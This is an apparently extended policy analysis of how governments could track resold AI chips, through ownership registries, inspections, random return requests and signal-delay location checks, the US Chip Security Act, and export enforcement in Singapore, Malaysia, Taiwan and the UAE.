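Nvidia would register each chip's identifier and model when the chip is made. Chipmakers already give their products serial numbers, but anyone can print a copied number on a label. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip would be much harder to copy. The key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because an owner could move a separate component to another board. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. A registry could start with ordinary serial numbers and move to more secure identifiers later.

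In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes starting the record even earlier, when silicon wafers leave the factory to be cut up and packaged. If any went missing, the company that last held them would be responsible. Tracking the wafers looks fairly manageable, since fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The chain of custody would continue until the chip reached its final buyer, whose name would go into a directory of chip owners.

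When the Malaysian reseller sold the servers, it would list the 160 identifiers and name the Thai company as the buyer. The Thai company would then have to confirm that it had received the servers. Without that step, the reseller could send the chips to China and name any company as the new owner, and that company might never find out. The seller would have to confirm the sale too, because otherwise somebody could claim chips that belong to another company. The chips would stay in the reseller's name until both had confirmed.

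*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a non-profit registry that would give companies about seven days to record a transfer. The registry would check companies' identities when they opened an account and make them declare their real owners. Ideally, the buyer would also obtain a cryptographic signature from every chip, but a reseller would have to unpack and install each one to do this, so in practice many would confirm the information on the labels instead.

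If the Thai company moves four accelerators into another server, the registry has to update their location or chassis but not their owner. It therefore has to list individual accelerators as well as servers, or it could show eight H100s in a chassis that is actually empty. A repair can require two updates, because the failed chip goes back to the repairer and the customer receives a replacement with a different identifier.

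Scrapping is the easiest part to abuse. An owner who wants to sell a working chip secretly can report it as broken, and the registry would then stop tracking it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and would ban the resale of salvaged parts without permission. These rules would be expensive for a dealer with a few failed cards. For most owners, investigating large losses might be enough, as Shavit suggests.

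Renting doesn't change a chip's owner, so an ordinary ownership registry would not include the Chinese customers who use Megaspeed's chips. The LessWrong proposal would also record rentals, with simpler entries for low-risk customers. Recording rentals would require far more entries, since cloud customers can rent a chip by the hour.

### The main designs

Convergence Analysis evaluated a registry meant mainly to enforce export controls. BIS would run it, starting with the main American vendors. It could be modeled on US rules for military goods, which already require American companies to report certain transfers. The group left out special hardware because it would be difficult to build and owners could probably bypass it. A president could order BIS to create the registry, but BIS would probably need more money from Congress to enforce it.

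Shavit's directory would instead let inspectors pick chips at random and check whether any had helped to train an AI model in breach of agreed rules. This requires a much more complete registry than export enforcement does. If a country had a million chips and the registry missed 5% of them, it would still be very useful to an export investigator, but the missing 50,000 could be used to train a large model.

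Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could secretly build a factory for unregistered "ghost chips", at least for chips near the state of the art. The registry is one of many options they describe, and they say that not every co-author supports every option.

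In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making the registry part of a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would have to meet international AI safety standards to import the best chips. He thinks the registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is mainly a distributor or used-equipment dealer, so this first phase would mostly cover the sales officials can already trace most easily. Random audits and a full chain of custody would come later.

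*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry as part of a system that could halt very large AI training runs. An international body would set standards, keep the records and warn national regulators and suppliers about suspicious owners, though it might have no formal power over governments.

The most far-reaching proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its members would have to register every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country, and wait for the treaty body's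 approval. The draft applies this rule to "any planned transfer", but the commentary says that the treaty does not require every loose chip to be registered, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover small sales.

| Proposal | Who runs it | Which chips count | Who may see the data | How it binds foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips; small private purchases may be exempt | Inspecting governments and the owners they inspect | Their governments agree to take part |
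| Sastry and colleagues | Not settled | New chips for AI supercomputers | Policymakers and auditors | Liability for diversion; legal basis not settled |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | US government | Wider foreign direct product rule; loss of future supplies |
| OHGOOD | International non-profit | Chips useful for training high-risk AI | Everyone, by default | Treaty, sanctions, national law or a deposit |
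| Belfield | United States and its allies | State-of-the-art AI chips | Participating governments | Countries outside the agreement can't import the chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | International technical body | Chips above a performance threshold | The body, which warns regulators and suppliers | Customs seizures; withheld updates and support |
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty body overseen by the US and China | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Treaty body and, in part, member governments | National law in member states; sales to other states normally refused |

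BIS could probably start a registry soonest, because it would need the cooperation of only a few American companies. It would also face the most resistance abroad, since foreign companies would be reporting to the US government. A treaty would give the registry more legitimacy, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the treaty body's decisions. In principle, either could block the sale of a few servers between two companies in Brazil.

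Taiwan makes most AI chips but cannot easily sign treaties. One precedent is its acceptance of nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting systems for nuclear material. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them instead of measuring them in bulk and allowing for error, as they must with uranium.

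*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year. That seems right for building the database, but optimistic for securing the cooperation of thousands of owners in countries that have not joined any agreement.

Congress is considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the possible means, from which the Commerce Department would choose. An inventory could show that chips had left the approved site, but the bill would not create a register of who bought them next. In November lawmakers were still negotiating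 whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

### Chips sold before the registry began

Shavit conceded in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Companies have now sold far more, including the chips already smuggled into China.

If sales keep growing quickly, older chips will soon be a small part of the total. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If the world's stock of AI computing power also doubled every year, a registry that covered only new chips would contain this share of it after *n* years:

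1 − (1/2)^n

That is half after one year and 88% after three. But a registry of new chips would help little with resale, because it would not include the H100s likely to reach the second-hand market in the next few years. To track those, it would have to include chips that people already own.

The large cloud companies could enrol their chips from their own inventories. Small owners would be harder to reach, and a smuggler could use the enrolment period to register diverted chips in the name of a new company. If Nvidia's production and sales records showed that a chip had first gone to a different buyer, the registry could ask the new company how it got the chip.

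Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find undeclared clusters of 100,000 H100s, and probably clusters of 10,000 too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 160 chips in Thailand would be near the difficult end of this range.

### False entries and refusals

Requiring two confirmations doesn't help if both companies are lying. A registry would have shown Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, as the owner of every chip. If the allegations are true, Company-1 would not have recorded the next transfer. The entries would have looked normal until somebody compared them with the chips in the building.

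The registry would still have made Company-1 responsible for any missing chips. At present an owner can say that it sold a server last year and lost the paperwork. That would be a weaker defense if the law held the last registered owner liable. Liability would give a company with assets and a reputation a strong reason to record its sales and check its buyers, but it may not deter a shell company with no money.

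A registry can also catch some lies without an inspection. If two companies try to register the same identifier, at least one of them has a falsely labeled chip or is making a false claim. If a dealer buys 500 chips, sells 300 and reports 150 broken, the failure rate alone is a reason to investigate.

Some owners would refuse to register, and BIS has little leverage over a foreign owner that needs nothing more from American suppliers. Convergence Analysis suggests extending the foreign direct product rule to cover reporting and cutting off companies that don't comply, but BIS would first have to identify those companies.

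### Chips that states keep secret

Governments have security reasons for staying out of a registry. An intelligence agency may not want anyone to know how many AI chips it has, and a list of military data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. They acknowledge that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement.

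A state could also let a civilian company buy the chips and then report them as destroyed. The treaty's destruction certificates are meant to prevent this. The problem is smaller for domestic export enforcement, since BIS does not need to publish what the Pentagon owns. But a registry meant to reassure rival countries has to account for government chips, because rivals worry about those most.

A registry based on American vendors would also miss chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. The draft treaty would include them, and names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster above its limit. China would have to agree to this, and has less reason to while the United States restricts its access to American chips.

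### Reasons to register without a legal duty

A company can attach conditions to its own products in countries where BIS has no power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cutting off owners who don't comply from technical support and from updates to firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Nvidia and the server builders could also withhold warranty repairs, and none of these measures would require taking the owner to court.

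This would probably work well on ordinary data centres, which need security fixes and don't want to lose warranty repairs over a missing form. It would work less well on smugglers, whose customers already do without Nvidia's support. An old driver also keeps working, and a warranty may have expired by the time a chip reaches its second or third owner. A vendor would need to tie new software to a check of the chip's identity. Otherwise, an unregistered owner could get a copy from somebody else.

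Resale value may be a better incentive for used equipment. A data centre buying an old server could check that the seller was its registered owner, and a bank could do the same before accepting chips as collateral. If enough buyers insisted on a valid registry entry, unregistered chips would sell for less, which would give owners a reason to keep their records up to date. In the Chinese black market, though, buyers already know the chips are diverted, so a missing entry would hardly affect the price.

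Under the LessWrong proposal, the chipmaker would pay a refundable deposit, perhaps 5% of the chip's cost. The registry would return it in five yearly instalments to whoever was the registered owner at the time. An owner who let the record lapse would lose money, and an unclaimed instalment would be a sign to officials that a chip might be missing. Only the few companies that make chips would have to agree to the scheme at the start.

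But 5% is too little to stop smuggling. The deposit on a $300,000 server would be $15,000, while the seller could gain $150,000 at the 50% premium reported in China in 2025. After three instalments only $6,000 of the deposit would be left, so the incentive would be weakest for used servers. A much larger deposit might deter smugglers, but it would tie up a lot of money and be hardest on small companies. Even at 5%, the deposits on Nvidia's data-centre sales for the quarter to October 2026 would have been about $5.4 billion, if all that revenue came from registered chips.

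### Surveillance, trade secrets, cost and lost sales

Sastry and colleagues consider how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a registry. They respond that governments already track people crossing borders and many financial transactions, and that a registry could leave out small-scale consumers. Belfield similarly notes that about 1 in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. These points answer the concern well for individuals, but they do less to reassure foreign companies.

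Nvidia's slogan against chip tracking is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply on their campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill explicitly forbids these. A registry based only on sales records would need nothing new inside the chip. Nvidia's objection is stronger if software updates depend on registration, because a vendor could then make a chip less useful over time by withholding updates.

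The LessWrong proposal would make the register public by default, which is a serious problem for trade secrets. Publication would help competitors, and it might let thieves match new entries with ship or flight data to find valuable shipments. The author suggests delaying publication or hiding some details. For the used market, a more limited service would probably be enough: a buyer could enter an identifier and learn only whether the seller was the registered owner. Investigators would have fuller access.

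The database itself should be cheap, since vehicle registries handle far more entries. Most of the cost would come from identifying the chips inside used servers, checking companies' identities and inspecting sites. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Either way, keeping a list of owners is technically much simpler than locating a running chip.

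Lost sales are harder to judge, since some foreign buyers might choose Chinese chips to avoid an American registry. Convergence Analysis expects little harm to innovation or Western competitiveness, and Belfield points out that buyers need a steady supply of the newest chips. Both views depend on American chips staying well ahead. If Chinese chips become good enough for most buyers, the threat to cut off an unregistered owner will also be much weaker.

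## How can a chip's reported owner and location be checked?

Resale reports and registry entries are only as reliable as the people who file them. Testing one means comparing it with the chip itself, or at least with records that the owner didn't write. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think could be working within about a year. The table covers the main checks on a chip's owner and location. The last column gives their rating of how reliably each check would detect a violation, which is based on judgement, not tests.

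| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | Who must agree | After a resale | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | The papers for the sampled chips agree | Staff time | Each company that holds papers | Only if the new owner shares its files | Low |
| Ownership research | Who owned the buyer at the time of sale | Analysts and company data | The buyer, for unpublished records | Each new seller must repeat it | Medium |
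| Site inspection | The sampled chips were there that day | Travel and trained inspectors | The owner, plus the host government if officials go | Only if inspectors know the new owner | High |
| Video inspection | The same, with less certainty | Cameras and staff time | The owner | Only if inspectors know the new owner | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner can produce chosen chips quickly | Shipping, spare chips, secure storage | The owner | Only if a registry names the new owner | High |
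| Signal delay | A running chip is within some distance of a server | Firmware and a server network | The owner, who must keep the chip online | Yes, if the new owner keeps it online | High |

A chip's owner and location need separate checks. If a Malaysian data centre sells its servers to another company in the same building, every chip will still pass a location check, even though the sale is an in-country transfer that may need a licence. Researching the owner is not enough either, because a genuine Malaysian company can still ship its chips to China.

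### Documents and ownership research

To trace documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and collects the licence, export filing, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement for each. The auditor checks that the names, quantities and destinations match, then compares them with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. This is cheap because software could do much of the reading, and nobody has to enter a data centre. But documents can match and still be false, like those that Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly received. After a resale, the auditor also depends on the new owner to share its records.

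Sellers already do some ownership research, mostly by collecting a customer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have the seller also collect the parent companies, the real owners and their shareholdings, the directors and the address of every site where the chips will run. The seller would screen all of these against the Entity List and other US government lists, probably with commercial software that searches company filings for hidden links. It would then file a signed form with BIS. The software can only find links that are in its data, so a new shell company in a country with poor company records could easily pass.

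A seller can also compare the order with the buyer's line of business. This takes little effort, but a careful buyer would set up or acquire a company with a plausible reason to need the chips.

Ownership research happens before a sale, so it can't show what the buyer does later. It probably wouldn't have exposed Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, if that was a real company whose executives had agreed to take part in the scheme. After a resale, the duty to research the next buyer passes to the reseller, which may not have the software to do it.

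### Inspections in person and by video

Before a site inspection, the company would send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the receiving logs. Inspectors would then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. They would also have to check that the machines work, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. And they would have to check the identity of the people showing them round, since one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

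A better test than reading a chip's label is to have the running chip sign a message with its secret cryptographic key. This takes longer, so inspectors could read many labels and ask for signatures from only some of the chips.

Inspectors don't always need a perfect list. If a company has bought 10,000 servers and its building has room for only 1,000, they can see the problem without reading a serial number. However, a visit is expensive and only shows what was there that day. BIS also has few officers abroad, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep site inspections for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something odd.

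Video inspections are cheaper. The data centre can install fixed cameras that an auditor watches remotely. The UN's nuclear inspectors use cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN weapons inspectors in Iraq monitored missile-engine test stands with remote-controlled cameras. Alternatively, an employee can walk through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions.

The company could show the auditor a recording or an AI-generated video. To make this harder, the auditor can ask the employee, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Cameras can also sign their footage with their own keys, and fixed cameras can film each other. AI video will probably keep improving, though, so the "medium" rating may not last.

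A more basic limitation of cameras and inspectors is that they cover only reported sites. Nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A reseller's unlisted warehouse poses a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

### Third-party auditors

Private auditors could do most of these checks instead of officials. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect sites, direct video walkthroughs and review sellers' customer files. No such accreditation exists for chip exports today. An auditor could work under a contract with the chips' owner, whereas US officials need the host government's agreement. The contract could require the owner to accept visits and to impose the same duties on anyone who buys the chips. The checks could then continue after a resale, as long as each seller imposed those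 duties on the buyer and each owner complied.

The main risk, familiar from financial auditing, is that an auditor chosen and paid by the data centre has a reason not to look closely. BIS could assign auditors itself, re-inspect a few sites and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious problems. BIS would still need staff for this, but far fewer than if it inspected every site itself.

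### Random return requests

BIS could also ask owners to send chips in for inspection. It would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine each chip, including for replicas and switched labels, and send it back. The short deadline would make it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country in time, and BIS could require an established courier to show where the parcel was sent from.

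The number of requests needed is surprisingly small. If a share *m* of an owner's chips is missing, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − m)^n

With 5% missing and 60 requests, that is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The result depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Sixty requests work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000, and slightly better for a very small fleet.

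| Share missing | Chance that 60 requests find at least one | Requests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Nearly 100% | 7 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |

The first row shows the Megaspeed case, in which about 50,000 of 136,000 imported chips were not in Nvidia's count. Seven random requests would very likely have confirmed a gap that large. They are much less likely to catch an owner that sells only a few chips.

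Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would be little trouble because data centres already swap out failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But that is only about five chips a year, and 60 requests to the same centre would mean twelve times as many removals as usual. The requests would equal normal replacements only in a fleet of

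60 / 0.0045 ≈ 13,300 chips

The burden is therefore small only if BIS spreads the 60 requests over a very large fleet or over all the chips in a country. BIS could also reduce the burden by lending replacements while it examines the originals. Removing a chip may still be awkward in the newest racks, where accelerators share liquid-cooled trays with other processors.

An honest owner may be unable to meet a request, for example because the chip is away for repair, so a missed deadline should lead to an inspection before any penalty. Resale is a bigger problem, because BIS will send the request to the first owner if the registry still lists that company. An honest first owner would name the buyer, and BIS could then send the buyer a request, but each unreported sale adds another step and another company that may not answer.

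### Timing a chip's reply

The signal-delay method avoids some of this because it contacts the chip directly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

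Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200 × (reply time / 2)

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually closer than that, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply. Ordinary delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

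This check works better in places farther from China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. But the southern end of China's Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China. Ruling it out would require a limit of about 8 milliseconds or another server nearer the border.

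The method can also be fooled, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the chip's secret key as the main security issue.

The method can't locate chips during shipping or in storage, because a chip that is switched off can't sign anything and a chip in a crate has no network connection. This matters for resale, since used servers may wait months for a buyer. A landmark server couldn't distinguish twenty servers in a Malaysian dealer's warehouse from twenty that a smuggler had taken to China and kept offline. Regulators would have to decide how long a chip may stay offline before its owner has to explain.

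If the dealer sold the servers to a company in Bangkok and the new owner connected them, a server in Kuala Lumpur could no longer get a reply from them within 10 milliseconds, because Bangkok is about 1,200 kilometres away. BIS could then learn that the chips had moved even if nobody had reported the sale, but it would still have to find out who had bought them.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. With a million chips enrolled, the higher server estimate comes to only $12.50 per chip per year.

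Signal delay works best as a first filter for the more expensive checks. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, of which 9,600 reply in time and 400 are silent, and suppose that half of the silent ones are gone. Sixty random requests across the whole fleet would find at least one missing chip with a probability of about 70%. Five requests among the silent chips would do so with a probability of

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

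#### Tests and Nvidia's software

Developers have built a rudimentary prototype that works on H100s. This is encouraging for tracking second-hand chips, because it suggests that chips already in use could support the method after a software update. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want it to fail. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

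Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. It confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia was more direct a year later, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

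Its total of more than 100,000 chips is modest compared with Megaspeed's imports alone. Voluntary uptake is also weak evidence about diversion, since a company planning to smuggle its chips would be unlikely to sign up.

That is presumably why Nvidia made the tool compulsory on 30 November 2026 for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). These measures should give Nvidia a much better idea of where its customers' chips are, but they don't by themselves give BIS the same information, and Nvidia could change its policy later.

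### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

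The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it would newly require businesses to track their chips. *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) describes a compulsory security mechanism for exported data-centre AI chips. As of 9 December, the bill still needed votes in the House and Senate and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one seems likely to pass.

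The act's terms changed during the year and may have changed again in the final negotiations. A detailed version from June is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips within a year of enactment. Although people often call the bill a location-tracking law, the mechanism could be any of these:

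- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks through a landmark server
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large Malaysian cloud company might have to respond to landmark servers, while a large American one might only have to sign a statement instead. To qualify for this, the American company would have to keep secure control of its chips' operation, repair and disposal, so it couldn't ignore what happened to its surplus chips.

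The June version would apply when somebody exports or reexports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 already in Malaysia would therefore need a mechanism only when its owner sold it. This would help track resale, provided that used-equipment dealers hear about the rule and Nvidia supports the older chips. Sales inside the United States would be exempt, as under the CNAS proposal.

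Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would be close to a registry, but keeping it is optional, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory. She also points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, which gives an owner time to prepare.

She also complains about speed. The original 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026 and the June deadlines survive, Commerce would report to Congress in July 2027, propose regulations in September and finish them by December. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030. A year seems reasonable for writing a rule that works in dozens of countries, but Commerce could require inventories much sooner than new firmware.

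The June text also has a weaker reporting requirement than the March one. Under the March text, the final rule had to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a company could notice that 2,400 chips had stopped responding and have no specific duty under this rule to tell anybody.

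The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the March version to cost BIS about $12 million up to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra employees. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also finds that supplying information would cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because CBO doesn't count conditions for an export licence as a mandate.

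### Security, privacy and trust

Nvidia has long warned against building backdoors and kill switches into its chips. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers a target. But advanced chips already contain the secret keys used in the signal-delay method, and the method only requires the chip to reply to a landmark server, without giving the server any power to shut it down.

The June amendment partly answers the objection. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware. But it also leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged, so it is weaker than the outright ban that the bill's supporters describe. An explicit prohibition would reassure customers more and would not weaken the location check.

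Measuring signal delay reveals less private information than most of the alternatives. It may reveal only that a chip is within several hundred kilometres of a server, whereas an inspector sees the building and an inventory lists everything in it. Privacy is a greater concern with software that also collects data on how the servers are running, since a cloud company may not want Nvidia to know how busy its machines are. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the amendment directs Commerce to propose flexible arrangements for them.

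Winning foreign customers' trust may be the hardest problem. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China objects to the three chip measures, which target it. The reaction of other buyers matters more, because the requirement could also cover Nvidia chips imported by companies elsewhere, such as in South Korea. A South Korean company that has never broken a rule might resent having to prove to Americans every week where its computers are. If the landmark servers belong to Nvidia, the company would also have to trust its supplier's measurements in any dispute. Having an independent auditor run some of the servers would help with that.

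The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) argued that better detection of smuggling could let more partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments" of advanced hardware. Accepting the checks in exchange could be worthwhile for a Singaporean cloud company that now needs a licence. But the June amendment only asks Commerce for any recommendations it may have on loosening the rules for chips with security mechanisms. Foreign buyers would therefore have to accept the checks before knowing whether licences would become easier to get.

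## What do governments outside the United States do about resold chips?

The government of the country where a chip is located can do much that the US government can't. Its courts can order a reseller to hand over sales records, its police can search a warehouse, its customs officers can inspect shipments, and its prosecutors can charge people who live there.

In the Megaspeed investigation, Singapore's police used powers that BIS lacked. In June 2025, they interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport, which they kept for eight months. The US check on the same day was voluntary, according to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

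But Singapore lacked records that the United States could get. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination. To find out, they needed records from the supplier, Super Micro, and from the countries further along the route. Singapore says Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little.

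Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 but says it learned of the earlier American one only from the June check. If so, both governments investigated the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing. US agencies often have reasons not to disclose an open case. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed the case in Washington in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking.

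The police found too little evidence against Huang, but they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

### Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the UAE

| | Main law on exports | Permit or notice | Known enforcement | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Permit for goods on Singapore's own list | Four people and four companies charged, mainly under other laws | Seeks "trusted access" for its companies |
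| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Permit for US AI chips leaving or passing through; none to import | At least five linked seizures | Tells data centres to comply; wants importers' names |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Permit for strategic goods | Indictments in August 2026 | Not one of the five countries; plans closer alignment |
| UAE | 2021 law on non-proliferation goods | Permit for listed goods | No AI chip case appears to be public | Not one of the five countries; relies on deals with Washington |

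Singapore's list of strategic goods follows international agreements, and the government doesn't add an item merely because the United States controls it. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" but expects companies to take them into account. Companies face no penalty merely for failing to do so. Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation in buying servers, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

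Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it used a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act to require a permit for high-performance AI chips of US origin that leave or pass through the country. The government clearly meant "US origin" to cover Nvidia's chips, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under the same clause, a company must give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item if it knows or suspects that somebody will misuse it.

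However, Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to say who their end users are, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The Malaysian reseller that sends 20 used H100 servers to Thailand would need a Malaysian permit for the shipment, but the permit office would have no record that the reseller bought the servers from a local data centre.

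The permit rule gives customs officers a reason to stop shipments. On 15 October 2026, they found 30 AI servers, declared as electronic components, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were in transit between two Asian countries. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million). Customs linked at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit (around US$24 million) in total, to the same suspected syndicate. That is less than a twentieth of the $510 million of servers that Super Micro's intermediary allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. Still, Malaysia could stop these shipments without proving that anyone had broken American law.

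Taiwan's government has the weakest powers relative to its importance in the AI chip trade. In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The government was considering controls on chips above a certain level of computing power, and it updated its list of restricted foreign buyers that month, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). A week later, the economy minister said that officials had begun amending the law but had to consult the security, science and finance authorities, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026).

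By November the economy ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement between the two governments (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Exporters who illegally send AI servers to China would face five-year prison terms (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). Such a law would matter more in Taiwan than elsewhere because so many servers are first shipped from there.

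The United Arab Emirates (UAE) requires permits to export, reexport or tranship listed dual-use goods. Its most important commitments on AI chips are in its agreements with the United States, which is also why the November rule changed less there. The United States has required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE since 2023.

### Responses to the November 2026 rule

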